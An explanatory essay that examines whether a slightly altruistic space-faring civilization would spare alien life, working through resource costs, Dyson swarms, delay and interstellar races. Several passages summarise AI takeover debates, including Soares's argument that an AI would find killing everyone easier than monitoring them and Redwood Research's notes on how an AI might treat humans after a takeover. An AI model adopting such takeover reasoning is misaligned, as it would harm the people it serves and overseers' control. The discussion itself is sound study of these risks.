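# Whether a Small Share of Human Altruism Would Be Enough to Spare Alien Life

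## What is the argument that a little altruism would be enough?

If people or their successors ever spread far beyond the Solar System, they may reach planets where something already lives. They would probably be much stronger than whatever they found, and could clear it away to use the planet and its star. Some writers on the long-term future expect them not to, because such a rich civilization would lose so little by leaving an inhabited planet alone that even a faint concern for others would protect it.

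In 2023 Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), imagined the situation from the aliens' side. The aliens are weaker than humans and very different from them, but can communicate clearly and have preferences about as coherent as human ones. Humans have no reason to kill them. Before the humans arrive, the aliens discuss whether they are about to die. One reasons that the humans gain nothing from murder and seem to care slightly about being nice, so "maybe they'll just let us do our thing" on a trillionth of the universe's resources. Another is sure that the humans will have strong opinions about how the aliens' society should look, and will impose a change that is as bad as murder for those who undergo it. Christiano thought the hopeful alien had the better argument. He was then debating with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research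 Institute whether a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those humanity would want it to have, would kill everyone, but he insisted that this part of the discussion was about humans.

### The five premises

The scene is only a sketch. Spelled out as an argument, it has five premises:

1. The resources that a civilization from Earth could reach are vast.
2. Set against a total of that size, sparing alien life costs only a tiny fraction, *f*.
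3. Humans or their successors would give at least *f* of what they have to weak others.
4. That concern extends to aliens, and it takes the form of leaving them alone.
5. Whoever decides what happens to an inhabited planet acts on the concern.

If all five hold, the aliens survive. Suppose that sparing them takes a quantity *c* of matter and energy out of a total *R*. The fraction required is then *f* = *c*/*R*, which falls as *R* grows. If humans would give a share *k* of their resources to weak others, that is enough whenever *k* ≥ *f*. Christiano put *k* for humanity well above a millionth, and the sunlight that reaches a planet is less than a billionth of its star's output. On those figures, there would be plenty left over even if aliens had to share what humans give with every other weak creature.

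The argument that space is big, so everyone can have some, includes only premises 1 and 2. Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized the AI version of this argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He wrote that asking a superintelligence to leave Earth its sunlight is like asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault would never notice the loss, but he would still say no, because even someone who would lose almost nothing by agreeing needs a reason to agree.

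The other premises are just as easy to break one at a time:

- **The total is small.** A civilization that never gets past three star systems, one of them inhabited, would have to forgo a third of everything it could use.
- **The cost is large.** The aliens may themselves lay claim to half the galaxies within reach, and then no fraction worth calling tiny would satisfy them.
- **The concern goes elsewhere.** People might devote a full hundredth of their wealth to the weak and spend all of it on dogs, whales and poorer humans. They might also spend it on the aliens, in the manner the gloomy speaker in Christiano's scene foresees.
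- **The wrong people decide.** A billion sympathizers at home are of little use if the crew of one ship does not share their feelings and the news takes a thousand years to travel back.

The argument needs every premise to hold, so moderate confidence in each gives rather low confidence in the whole. If someone gives each premise an 80% chance and treats them as independent, the chance that all of them hold is about one in three. The aliens' chance of survival could be higher than that, because the argument claims only that slight altruism would be *sufficient*. Even if the argument fails, other motives could protect them. Visitors might keep an alien biosphere for study, or hold back for fear of retaliation.

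### Resources, and what people want them for

Reachable resources are the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever get to. They are limited because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away too fast for any ship or signal to catch them. Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated that light leaving Earth now could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. That sphere holds about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those that astronomers can currently observe. A ship travelling at a steady half of light speed could reach only half as far, which cuts the volume to an eighth and leaves about 2.5 billion galaxies. These figures assume that the expansion will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts.

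Even so, a trillionth of 20 billion galaxies is a fiftieth of a galaxy, or two billion stars if the galaxy has a hundred billion. The hopeful alien in Christiano's scene is therefore counting on much more than one planet and its sunlight.

An expansionist civilization keeps spreading and uses the star systems it reaches. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) calls such aliens "loud", meaning that they expand fast, last long and visibly change the regions they occupy. All other aliens are "quiet". The argument assumes that humanity's descendants would be loud, since a civilization that stayed at home would threaten nobody. To use a star fully, a loud civilization might build a Dyson swarm, a shell of collectors that captures most of the star's light. A planet orbiting outside the shell would go dark unless the builders left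 a gap for it.

Whether they would mind leaving the gap depends on what they want the energy for. Most personal wants have diminishing returns. A second house adds less to a life than the first did, and a person who already owns a galaxy has hardly any use for one more star. Some goals are instead linear, which means that each further unit of resources is worth as much as the last. In an earlier essay, *Why might the future be good?* (2013), Christiano describes his own values as roughly linear, in that he considers a world with twice as many happy people twice as good. To somebody with linear values, losing one star out of a billion galaxies is as bad as losing one star out of two.

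The same essay contains a precursor to this argument. Christiano suspected there that altruists would be responsible for most of the value in the future even if they controlled only 1% of the resources. But those altruists do good by filling space with happy lives, which is a different aim from leaving existing creatures alone and can conflict with it when a star is already inhabited.

Christiano calls the concern in premise 3 "kindness", in a narrower sense than the everyday one. He means the share of its resources that an agent would give to helping weak existing agents get what they want. Wanting actual cows to get what cows want is kindness in this sense, but liking to have cows in the landscape is not if well-made replicas would make you as happy. Christiano had very low levels in mind, enough for a trivial effort to help a weak species but too little for a real sacrifice. He also allowed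 a second reading, in which the share is how much of a divided mind is kind.

### What sparing means, and for whom

Sparing alien life means not destroying or displacing it. Newcomers to an inhabited star system would give up least by leaving the inhabited planet its sunlight and taking the rest of the system. They would give up more by staying out of the system altogether, and more still if they also left its civilization neighbouring stars to expand into. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, similarly ranks options for how a powerful AI could treat humans, but includes less generous ones. An AI with extremely little motivation to help might boil the oceans and keep people alive in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. Aliens treated that way would still exist in some form, but the newcomers would have displaced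 them, so it does not count as sparing.

The kind of life on the planet also matters. *Space ethics to test directed panspermia* (2014), a paper about deliberately seeding other worlds with life, notes that how we should treat aliens depends on which ethical system we accept and on whether the life is microbial, sentient or intelligent.

Some planets may have only mindless life, such as microbes. Kindness as Christiano defines it does not obviously extend to microbes, because they have no wants in the ordinary sense, so anyone who protects them must value life for some other reason. *Ethical Exploration and the Role of Planetary Protection in Disrupting Colonial Practices* (2020) argues that alien microbes deserve moral consideration beyond their scientific interest, and rejects intelligence as the test. However, *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*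 (2026), in a short review of the field, reports a majority view that only sentient beings have moral status in their own right, alongside a widespread wish to err on the side of caution. Sparing microbes would at least take few resources, because they would not spread to other stars.

Many people who would not care about bacteria would care about sentient animals, because animals can suffer. But animals cannot explain what they want, and a visitor who pities them may feel obliged to interfere. Civilizations can explain what they want, bargain, object and plan to expand. This makes them the clearest candidates for kindness, but potentially also the ones that would take the most resources to spare. Christiano's weaker species falls in this group. It can communicate clearly and has coherent preferences, so the case for sparing it is easier to make than the case for sparing a planet of algae.

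NASA set a small precedent for sparing life that may not exist when it changed the final trajectory of its Galileo spacecraft to avoid even a remote chance of contaminating a hypothetical ecosystem on Jupiter's moon Europa. *Against the Empire* (2008) recounts this episode but argues that pristine biospheres cannot survive widespread colonization and economic exploitation, and that even if some local species were kept in isolated places, their habitat would no longer be whole. This seems right about planets that settlers exploit, but it applies less to a civilization that takes only the empty systems. The paper on seeding proposes something close to this, choosing newborn planets or systems still forming, where native life is least likely.

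Nobody knows how often the question would come up. No alien life of any kind has been found, so every figure for how common it is is an assumption. Hanson and colleagues estimate the spread of loud civilizations partly from the absence of any visible in the sky, but they concede that estimates for quiet ones are rather uncertain. Their model's results depend heavily on its inputs. For example, if quiet civilizations last a million years on average and some of them turn loud, the chance of that change must be below about one in ten thousand for us to expect that even one other quiet civilization has ever existed in our galaxy.

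### Who accepts the argument

Christiano is the argument's main defender, and he extends a weaker version of it to AI. Joe Carlsmith defends the ethic behind it in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024). He argues that aliens' desire not to die is in itself a reason not to kill them, and that people should help them on the aliens' own terms when doing so takes few resources. He would mostly leave alone even a peaceful civilization that used everything it had to make paperclips. His claim is largely about how people ought to behave, though he thinks they often do have such an ethic. He adds that strict utilitarianism lacks this ethic, since in theory a utilitarian with enough power could find a better use for everybody's atoms.

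The doubters dispute different premises. Yudkowsky denies that an AI that does not care about humans would spare them just because doing so takes few resources. According to Carlsmith, though, Yudkowsky grants that a nice human would not slaughter an alien civilization to escape from it. Soares doubts that people who cared about aliens would only leave them alone, and guesses that they would teach them the meaning of friendship. Oliver Habryka, who joined the same exchange, expects that after long reflection he would see no reason to favour existing beings over better ones that could replace them.

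## How much would it cost to leave alien life alone?

According to Premise 2, sparing alien life would mean giving up a tiny fraction *f* of everything that a civilization from Earth could reach. The size of *f* depends on how much the settlers leave to each inhabited planet and on how many such planets there are.

### The price of sunlight

A star shines equally in all directions, so at a distance *d* its light has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². A planet of radius *R* blocks a disc of area π*R*². The share of the star's output that it catches is therefore

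π*R*² / 4π*d*² = *R*² / 4*d*²

Earth's radius is about 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun is about 150 billion metres, so it intercepts 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky uses the same figure in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, and it agrees with Ord's estimates that the Sun emits 4 × 10²⁶ watts and Earth intercepts about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts.

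An Earth-sized planet catches a larger share of a dim star's light, because it has to orbit closer to stay warm. If the star is a hundredth as bright as the Sun, a planet as warm as Earth orbits at a tenth of Earth's distance and catches a hundred times the share that Earth catches of the Sun's light. Settlers who leave such a planet its light give up roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, whatever the star's brightness.

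### From one planet to all of them

Let *p* be the fraction of stars that have an inhabited planet, and assume for now that every star is like the Sun and every inhabited planet like Earth. If settlers leave all of these planets their sunlight, they give up *p* × 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the total. If they leave the whole systems untouched, they give up a fraction *p*. If they also leave each civilization some neighbouring stars to expand into, they give up *p* times the number of stars in each civilization's region, which is a thousand in the last column below.

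| Stars with an inhabited planet (*p*) | Sunlight only | Whole system | Region of 1,000 stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹² | 10⁻² | everything |
| 1 in a million | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ |
| 1 per galaxy (about 10⁻¹¹) | 4.5 × 10⁻²¹ | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁸ |

In the top right corner, the regions would overlap and leave nothing for the settlers. At the other extreme, if each of the 20 billion galaxies that Ord counts as reachable had one inhabited planet, those planets would together need the light of about nine Suns.

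Christiano thought that humans would give well over a millionth of their resources to weak others. Even if every star had an inhabited planet, a millionth would be two thousand times what it takes to leave those planets their sunlight. It would cover whole systems only if fewer than one star in a million had life, and thousand-star regions only if fewer than one in a billion did. A trillionth, the share that the hopeful alien in Christiano's scene had in mind, would still cover sunlight if fewer than one star in 450 had life. It would cover whole systems only if there were no more than about one inhabited planet for every ten galaxies.

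Most stars are dimmer than the Sun, so the figures in the sunlight column are too low. Ord puts the combined power of all reachable starlight at about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts and the number of reachable stars between 10²¹ and 10²³, so the average star would have between a tenth and a thousandth of the Sun's output. If the average were a thousandth and every star had a living planet, leaving those planets their sunlight would take about half a millionth of the total power. That is a thousand times the simple estimate, but still within the budget.

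### How common is life?

We can learn little about *p* from Earth, the only known case, because anyone who asks how common life is will live on an inhabited planet, however rare such planets are. As far as anyone knows, *p* could be one in a hundred, or so low that Earth is the only planet with life within reach.

The best-known recent candidate for a second one is K2-18 b, which orbits a red dwarf 120 light years away. The James Webb Space Telescope detected a possible trace of dimethyl sulfide in its atmosphere, a molecule that on Earth comes overwhelmingly from ocean life. Brown (2026), in *On Earth, dimethyl sulfide is produced overwhelmingly by life in the oceans*, reports that scientists still dispute both the detection and whether chemistry without life could make the molecule. Parolari (2026), in *El James Webb parecía haber encontrado en K2-18b la señal química*, reports that independent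 teams have failed to confirm either dimethyl sulfide or the related dimethyl disulfide, and that the signal can disappear depending on how researchers process the data. For now, this is hardly a reason to change one's estimate of *p*.

Confirmed life on K2-18 b would be a strong reason to think that *p*, the share of stars with life, is well above a millionth, unless Earth's neighbourhood is unusual. Roughly 25,000 stars lie within 120 light years of the Sun, so if only one star in a million had life, the chance of finding any other inhabited planet that close would be about one in forty. With *p* well above a millionth, a budget of a millionth would no longer be enough to leave whole systems alone, though it would still easily be enough to leave inhabited planets their sunlight.

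There is some indirect evidence about how common alien civilizations are. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a study of how a civilization could spread between galaxies, calculates how many galaxies are close enough for travellers from them to have reached us already. The number is about 2.6 million if the travellers set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light, and 388 million if they set out five billion years ago at 99% of light speed. Since nobody seems to have arrived, civilizations that expand in this way are probably very rare, perhaps fewer than one per million galaxies. This inference is weakened by the fact that aliens who wanted to stay hidden could do so fairly easily, as Armstrong and Sandberg point out. It also doesn't apply to civilizations that stay at home, or to microbes.

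So *p* could be high for life in general and extremely low for civilizations, and settlers could treat the two differently. Suppose one star in a hundred has a planet with simple life and each galaxy has one civilization. If settlers left whole systems to both kinds of life, they would give up 1% of everything. If they left whole systems only to the civilizations, and left the simpler biospheres just the sunlight that reaches their planets, they would give up 10⁻¹¹ plus 4.5 × 10⁻¹², or about one part in 70 billion.

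### Why sunlight may cost more than it seems

The figure of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ includes only the light that lands on the planet, and a simple gap in a Dyson swarm would let out much more. Armstrong and Sandberg would build the swarm at about Mercury's distance from the Sun. The Sun is about a hundred times as wide as Earth, so the gap would need a radius of about 430,000 kilometres for people on Earth to see the whole Sun. Around 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's output would escape through the gap, which is 30,000 times what Earth receives. The builders could catch most of the surplus by putting more collectors further out, around the edges of the beam. Without these, a budget of a millionth would cover the gaps only if fewer than about one star in fourteen had life.

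Heat is a more awkward problem. Nearly all the energy the swarm collects eventually turns into heat, whatever it is used for, and the swarm must radiate that heat away. If it radiates evenly in all directions, a planet outside it receives about as much power from the swarm as it used to get from the star. The planet also still gets sunlight through the gap, so its total intake doubles. Temperature rises with the fourth root of absorbed power, so the planet becomes about 19% hotter on the absolute scale. For Earth, that would be a rise of roughly 50 degrees Celsius, enough to kill most of the life the gap was meant to protect. To prevent this, the builders would have to point their radiators away from the planet or shade it from the swarm's heat. Neither takes much energy, but the builders must care enough about the planet's life to design the swarm that way.

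Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, studied a sphere made of solar cells, which work badly when hot. Only a sphere larger than Earth's orbit would keep the cells cool enough and let life on Earth continue, and even that would warm the planet. Thompson's article about the study, *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, puts the warming for large spheres at 140 degrees. Peters's compromise is a partial sphere a little over twice as far from the Sun as Earth is. It would generate 4% of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than three degrees. Settlers who could do no better would give up 96% of the star's power, almost as much as if they left the whole system alone. However, Peters based this design partly on how much material the Solar System could supply, so protecting Earth does not account for all of the missing 96%. A more advanced civilization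 might also have something better than solar cells.

The settlers would also have to leave the planet's matter unused. They would not need it to build the swarm, since Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be enough and that the job takes less than 0.1% of the mass of the Sun's planets. But the settlers might want all the matter they could get. Earth has about three millionths of the Sun's mass, which is a much larger fraction than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, but a budget of a millionth would still be enough if fewer than a third of all stars had life.

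### Settlers who want the star

The sunlight figure doesn't apply at all if the settlers would rather take the star apart than collect its light. Ord notes that less than 0.1% of stars' mass will ever leave as starlight, whereas matter falling into a black hole gives off 5.7% of its mass as light on the way in. A power station that used this process would get more than fifty times as much energy from a star's gas as the star itself will ever give out. The gas is also useful as material for computers. A computer's maximum speed depends on the energy it contains, nearly all of which is in its mass, so settlers who wanted as much computing as possible would see a burning star as unused material.

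Nobody knows whether dismantling a star is feasible. Lifting all of the Sun's gas out of its gravity would take as much energy as the Sun emits in tens of millions of years, but fusing one kilogram of its hydrogen releases enough energy to lift more than a thousand others. If settlers can dismantle stars, preserving a planet's sunlight means leaving the whole star intact, and the share of resources they give up rises from *p* × 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to almost *p*. The first two columns of the table then become nearly the same, and setting aside a millionth of all resources is enough only if life is rare.

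The settlers could give up less by taking the star and replacing its light, if the planet's inhabitants could accept that. To supply an Earth-sized planet, they would have to fuse about 300 kilograms of hydrogen per second. Over five billion years this adds up to about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of the Sun's mass, so the planet's own matter would again be most of what they gave up. The planet would stay in its orbit as long as the star's mass remained inside that orbit and was spread evenly around the centre. The change might not affect the planet's biosphere, but a civilization there would notice it and would then depend on the settlers for light.

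Counting all matter as a resource also increases the total, so leaving whole systems costs a smaller share of it. By Ord's figures, stars make up about 1% of the mass within reach. Almost all the rest is dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, and gas spread so thinly between the galaxies that it may not be worth collecting. If settlers could use all of it, leaving whole systems would cost about *p*/100, but this seems too speculative to rely on.

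### The cost of delay

Sparing aliens might also slow the settlers down, and every year of delay puts more galaxies out of reach. Ord calculates that the reachable region loses about one part in five billion of its volume each year, or about three galaxies. Waiting a million years would put about 0.02% of the region out of reach, a hundred million years 2%, and a billion years 20%. Stars also burn during the delay. A star with five billion years left loses the same proportion of its remaining light each year, though Ord considers this loss insignificant if settlers can use the mass of stars as well as their light.

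Delaying the whole expansion by a year would mean losing galaxies that hold about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of everything. Leaving every inhabited planet its sunlight for good would mean giving up even less. If one star in a hundred had life, it would be equivalent to a delay of eight days. A budget of one millionth of everything, spent entirely on waiting, would last for 5,000 years, and a budget of one trillionth would last for less than two days.

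If an AI took over Earth and kept humans alive, Redwood Research thinks the main drawback for the AI would be delay. It guesses that working around humans would probably slow the AI's industry by less than a month, and would lose the AI well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. At Ord's rate, a month's delay would lose less than two parts in a hundred billion.

Aliens should cause less delay than that, because the expansion does not start from their planet. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, a swarm around the Sun launches small self-copying probes directly at every reachable galaxy, using at most about six hours of the Sun's output. Each probe that arrives builds its own swarm and sends more probes to nearby stars, so two or three generations are enough to reach nearly every star. An inhabited system is one destination among billions, so the probes can use another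 star instead. Checking each system for life before building anything would take some time, but even if every generation took a year to do it and the whole expansion had to wait, the loss from a three-year delay would be less than a billionth.

Patient settlers might not count the waiting as a loss. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, probes launched at half the speed of light can reach 116 million galaxies, those at 80% can reach 762 million, and those at 99% can reach 4.1 billion. (These numbers are lower than Ord's because the probes coast and gradually lose speed, and because the count includes only bright galaxies.) Faster ships can reach so many more galaxies that it makes sense to spend a long time improving them before leaving. Ord estimates that a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes the ships faster by even one part in five billion, and that waiting millions of years may not matter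 much. Settlers who planned to wait anyway could use the time to look for life and decide what to do about it.

Redwood Research points out that an AI which cares much more about the near future than the distant future could value a lost month at more than a millionth of what it has. The same goes for impatient people. Redwood also warns that if several AIs are racing each other and cannot agree to slow down, whichever one stopped to protect humans could lose a substantial share of its resources. Groups of settlers racing for the same galaxy would be in a similar position. A group that arrived a month late might find the galaxy taken, even though the delay would lose humanity as a whole only a few parts in a hundred billion of its resources.

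## What if aliens compete for the same resources?

Settlers could spare aliens who want only the place where they already live by leaving them sunlight or whole systems. Some aliens may want more, and the settlers may also be competing with one another. In either case, sparing alien life could require settlers to give up much more than the size of the universe suggests.

### Room to expand

A civilization still confined to one planet when settlers find it may later want to spread, as the settlers did. By then the settlers will own all the stars around it. To leave it the future it would otherwise have had, they would have to keep some of those stars free, possibly for millions of years before the civilization wanted them.

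How much room it would otherwise have had depends on how far apart expansionist, or "loud", civilizations arise. Hanson and colleagues model each one as spreading in all directions at the same speed until it runs into another. They fit the model to the date of humanity's appearance, the number of very unlikely steps in the evolution of advanced life, and the absence of visible alien regions in the sky. They estimate that loud civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If humanity's descendants spread, they could meet a loud civilization in 200 million to two billion years.

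If this is right, humanity will get well under 1% of the 20 billion galaxies Ord counts as reachable. Hanson and colleagues include many small galaxies, so their average galaxy has only a hundred million stars. A trillionth of the smallest region would then be ten stars, compared with the two billion that the hopeful alien in Christiano's scene could count on if humans had every reachable galaxy to themselves. The table gives the share of their region that the settlers would give up for one civilization.

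| What the civilization keeps | Settlers with 100,000 galaxies | Settlers with 30 million galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| One star system | 10⁻¹³ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 1,000 stars | 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| One average galaxy | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| One galaxy like the Milky Way | 10⁻² | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Half of the region | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A one-millionth share would amount to ten million stars in the smaller region and thirty average galaxies in the larger one. An expansionist civilization would soon want more than either, though both seem generous to one that has never left its planet. The thousand stars nearest the Sun lie within about 40 light years. Ships leaving Earth at half the speed of light would reach the farthest of them in about 80 years and the far side of the Milky Way in about 150,000 years.

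So no fixed reserve would satisfy aliens with linear preferences for long. But it seems too demanding to say that settlers spare a civilization only if they give it everything it would have won without them. In the model, every loud civilization eventually runs out of room to expand, which is very different from going extinct. Aliens whose wants have diminishing returns would lose little by having only a reserve.

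The settlers could also use the reserve until the aliens arrived. Starlight that nobody collects is lost for good, so collecting it would not leave the aliens worse off, as long as the settlers kept the stars intact and actually left when the aliens came.

The estimated spacing could be wrong in either direction. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that civilizations may expand without visibly changing the regions they occupy. In that case the model would mainly limit how densely such civilizations are packed, and less how visible they are. Hanson, answering a similar criticism, pointed out that the original paper already considers large civilizations that astronomers have not noticed. If they exist, the empty sky no longer shows that they expand quickly, and at half the speed each would occupy an eighth of the volume. According to a reply quoted in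 *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Ord thinks it more likely that humans are alone in the part of the universe they can affect, which would leave them with nobody to share with.

### Meeting equals at a border

Unlike a civilization that is waiting for room, one that holds half of a contested region got there by its own expansion and is about as strong as the humans it meets. Hanson and colleagues leave open whether such neighbours would fight or keep peaceful borders.

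If aliens compete for the same resources, the outcome depends more on whether an attack would benefit the attacker than on kindness in Christiano's sense, which has little bearing here because it is help for the weak. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) assumes that an attack usually would not benefit the attacker. A civilization that can turn matter into energy could burn its resources rather than surrender them, so an invader would gain nothing and lose whatever it had used in the attack.

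In the original argument, *c* is what settlers give up by sparing aliens, so it excludes anything they could never have taken. If Sandberg is right, settlers lose nothing by respecting the border, and they would do so even if they cared about nobody on the other side. If he is wrong and conquest is profitable, settlers who would give a millionth of their resources to others will not give up half a region. A slight concern for the aliens could matter only when war and peace looked about equally profitable, and otherwise the outcome would depend on bargaining.

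Some weaker aliens could bargain too. A civilization with three star systems could never win a war, but it can make conquest pointless if it has the means to destroy those systems. However, Sandberg's reasoning does not apply to an invader who wants something other than resources.

### Could the aliens become dangerous?

Settlers might also destroy a civilization that wanted no extra room, for fear of what it could become. Soares made this argument about AI and humans in *But why would the AI kill us?*. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, he wrote, and the second could threaten the first even if humanity alone could not. He thought the first AI would find it easier to kill everyone than to monitor them well enough to prevent this. Settlers could reason the same way about a planet with early computers, whose inhabitants might be only a few centuries from building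 an AI as capable as the settlers' own.

Christiano replied that even a moderately advanced civilization could guard against humans using much less than a trillionth of its resources, and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble. Another commenter added that several superintelligent AI guards for every person would not use much energy compared with people's own bodies.

This reply seems stronger for aliens than for humans. Christiano concedes that a weak AI might have to kill people to make itself safe, but settlers who have crossed interstellar space would be strong enough to occupy the rest of the system and could watch every launch from the planet. Even if the settlers had only 100,000 galaxies, a trillionth of their resources would be ten stars. If each were a hundredth as bright as the Sun, together they would still give out about 200 million times as much energy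 as Earth receives from the Sun.

Guarding takes so few resources that the settlers may expect to lose more from the risk that remains. If a guarded civilization still had a one-in-a-billion chance of someday taking everything from the settlers, the expected loss would be a billionth of all they had, a thousand times what Christiano allows for the guards. A thousand such civilizations would use up a budget of a millionth. A small group might also be able to do unlimited damage. Hanson and colleagues mention that a civilization might trigger a decay of the vacuum, which would in effect destroy the universe. If one laboratory could do this, the guards would have to prevent every attempt.

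Guarding the aliens with few resources is also hard if they have room to expand. Aliens on one planet are easy to watch, but if they spread through a galaxy, the guards would have to cover millions of places, and the aliens would have the resources to resist. Settlers who relied on guards would therefore have a reason to keep the aliens on their planet and stop them from building powerful AI.

### Settlers in a race

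Even aliens who want nothing and threaten nobody could die if the settlers are racing one another. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled colonists who launch probes, or "seeds", from star to star. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty system, so whoever lands first gets it. Each colony grows for a while and then sends out seeds of its own, many of which do not survive the trip. Far from where the colonists can find congestion, the average number of new colonies that each colony founds is

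*G* = *N* / *A*

where *N* is the number of seeds it launches and *A* is the number it must launch for one to survive. If *G* is greater than 1, the colonists at the front are multiplying, and can afford to sacrifice some seeds for speed. Those who do so pull ahead and take the next stars. The front therefore speeds up until *G* falls to 1, when each colony on average founds just one more.

At that point the colonists at the front have no resources to spare, and a colony that spends some on kindness will on average leave fewer than one successor. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Some inhabited planets could therefore survive because the colonists ignored them, if their systems had nothing to support fast growth. He also suggests that such a wave may already have passed the Solar System.

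But aliens can't rely on being neglected. In Hanson's model, seeds try worse kinds of systems as the good ones fill up, and a slower wave might follow and use what the first one left. In March 1998, Wei Dai asked on a mailing list whether the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders and leave the interior relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interior would stay that way for very long.

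How much competition hurts slightly kind colonists depends on how many generations the race lasts. The number of seeds a colony can launch is proportional to the resources left after its fixed needs, so colonists who give away a millionth of their resources launch about a millionth fewer seeds. If they fly as fast as their rivals, their relative numbers fall by a millionth per generation and halve after about 700,000 generations. Crossing a billion light years in hops of ten light years would take a hundred million generations, and the kind colonists would disappear. With hops of a million light years, the journey would take a thousand generations and reduce their relative numbers by only 0.1%. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan needs only two or three generations.

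Sandberg also doubts that the race would use up many resources. Dust and radiation limit how fast a probe can safely fly, so beyond some point extra energy is useless. By his figures, one solar system's worth of mass could send over 5,000 tonnes of probes towards every star in the reachable universe at about 96% of the speed of light. He concludes that the resources spent on speed would be very small compared with the space they open up. Hanson's model does not contradict this, because he did not estimate what share of all resources the race would consume. Sandberg does allow that competitors who have reached the maximum safe speed might still waste resources by launching more probes, each hoping that one of its own gets through first.

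### What a delay costs one competitor

A late start barely reduces what humanity as a whole gets, but a group that starts late can lose its entire share to a competitor. Suppose two groups of settlers send equally fast ships to the same thousand galaxies, but one group leaves a month late because it stopped to look for life. If whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it, the late group gets none instead of about half, although the two groups together still get all thousand.

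Christiano draws this distinction in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, where he worries more about AIs fighting one another than about the small amount of resources needed to keep humans alive. The distinction applies equally to rival human factions.

A group that leaves slightly late or gives away a little can still win a race for resources. A slightly faster ship can make up for leaving late, and Sandberg finds that if two groups start together and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources can beat the other to every destination. A group with 60% of the resources could therefore give away a millionth and still win everywhere. Kindness on this scale would change who wins only if the rivals were almost exactly matched, or if both had reached the speed limit and extra resources no longer helped.

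Stopping on the way to gather resources can even be faster than flying directly. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources reaches a target 200 light years away in 240 years. Its poorer rival would need 361 years to fly there directly, but can arrive in 214 years if it first gathers resources from nearby systems.

A bigger problem is that one group's restraint may not save anyone, because a less scrupulous rival can take any inhabited system the group passes up. The group would do better to claim the system first and protect the planet. If Sandberg is right that nobody can profitably seize a claimed system, the planet would then be fairly safe.

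In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano discusses the more general hope that for any strategy an AI with bad goals could use to gain influence, people could find an equivalent one. By the same logic, kind settlers could race as ruthlessly as everyone else and be generous afterwards. This would suit settlers who want to fill space with happy lives, since they can do that once the race is over. But it wouldn't work for sparing a planet, because settlers who burn it for fuel during the race can't give it back later.

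An agreement to leave inhabited planets alone would solve much of the problem. If every group had to follow it, none would fall behind the others, and they would share the tiny loss of resources. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argues that whether our descendants plunder or preserve what they find depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Sandberg warns that settlers who are far enough apart can no longer enforce rules on each other, so they would need to agree on them before they leave. A group that valued expansion for its own sake might also refuse any rule that slowed it down.

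### A population that outgrows its resources

Abundance could also end without a race, if the population grew until it needed all the resources. If each of the 10²¹ to 10²³ reachable stars could support as many people as Earth does now, growth of 1% a year would fill them all in about 5,000 years, though even light would cross only a small part of the Milky Way in that time. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) argues more generally that colonization and reproduction cannot be exponential, because each entity takes up some space.

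Growth must therefore slow down, and how it slows affects how easily people can be generous. If people choose to have few children, each person can remain rich and generosity stays easy. If growth stops only when there is barely enough to live on, every resource left to aliens is one that could have supported more people. The sunlight that reaches a planet like Earth could power two million billion human bodies at 100 watts each. People who thought about how many lives it could support might refuse to give up that sunlight, however small a share of the star's output it was.

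Hanson argues in *The Great Filter* that colonists who choose not to replicate will be outnumbered by those who do. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* he quotes an opposing view from the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, who expected only peaceful civilizations to survive long enough to colonize the galaxy. They acknowledged that this restraint would have to extend, with very high precision, to every state and every individual. That condition is hard to meet, since a single group that keeps growing could eventually outnumber all the others.

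A fast-growing group can take over only if it can get more resources. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in empty star systems at the frontier. But once settlers own a system, they may be able to keep others out, so one family's growth would not use up another family's star. A reserve for aliens could last in the same way, even among poor people, if its owners or the law kept settlers out.

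### Which aliens remain cheap to spare

Microbes and animals will not compete for other stars, so the premise that sparing alien life takes only a tiny fraction of resources still holds for them. It also holds for civilizations that stay at home, although settlers cannot be sure that they always will. Suppose one civilization in 10,000 eventually starts to expand. If settlers promised half their region to any that did, they could expect to give up one part in 20,000 of it for each civilization they spared, which is fifty times a budget of a millionth. Promising only an average galaxy would reduce that expected share to at most a billionth.

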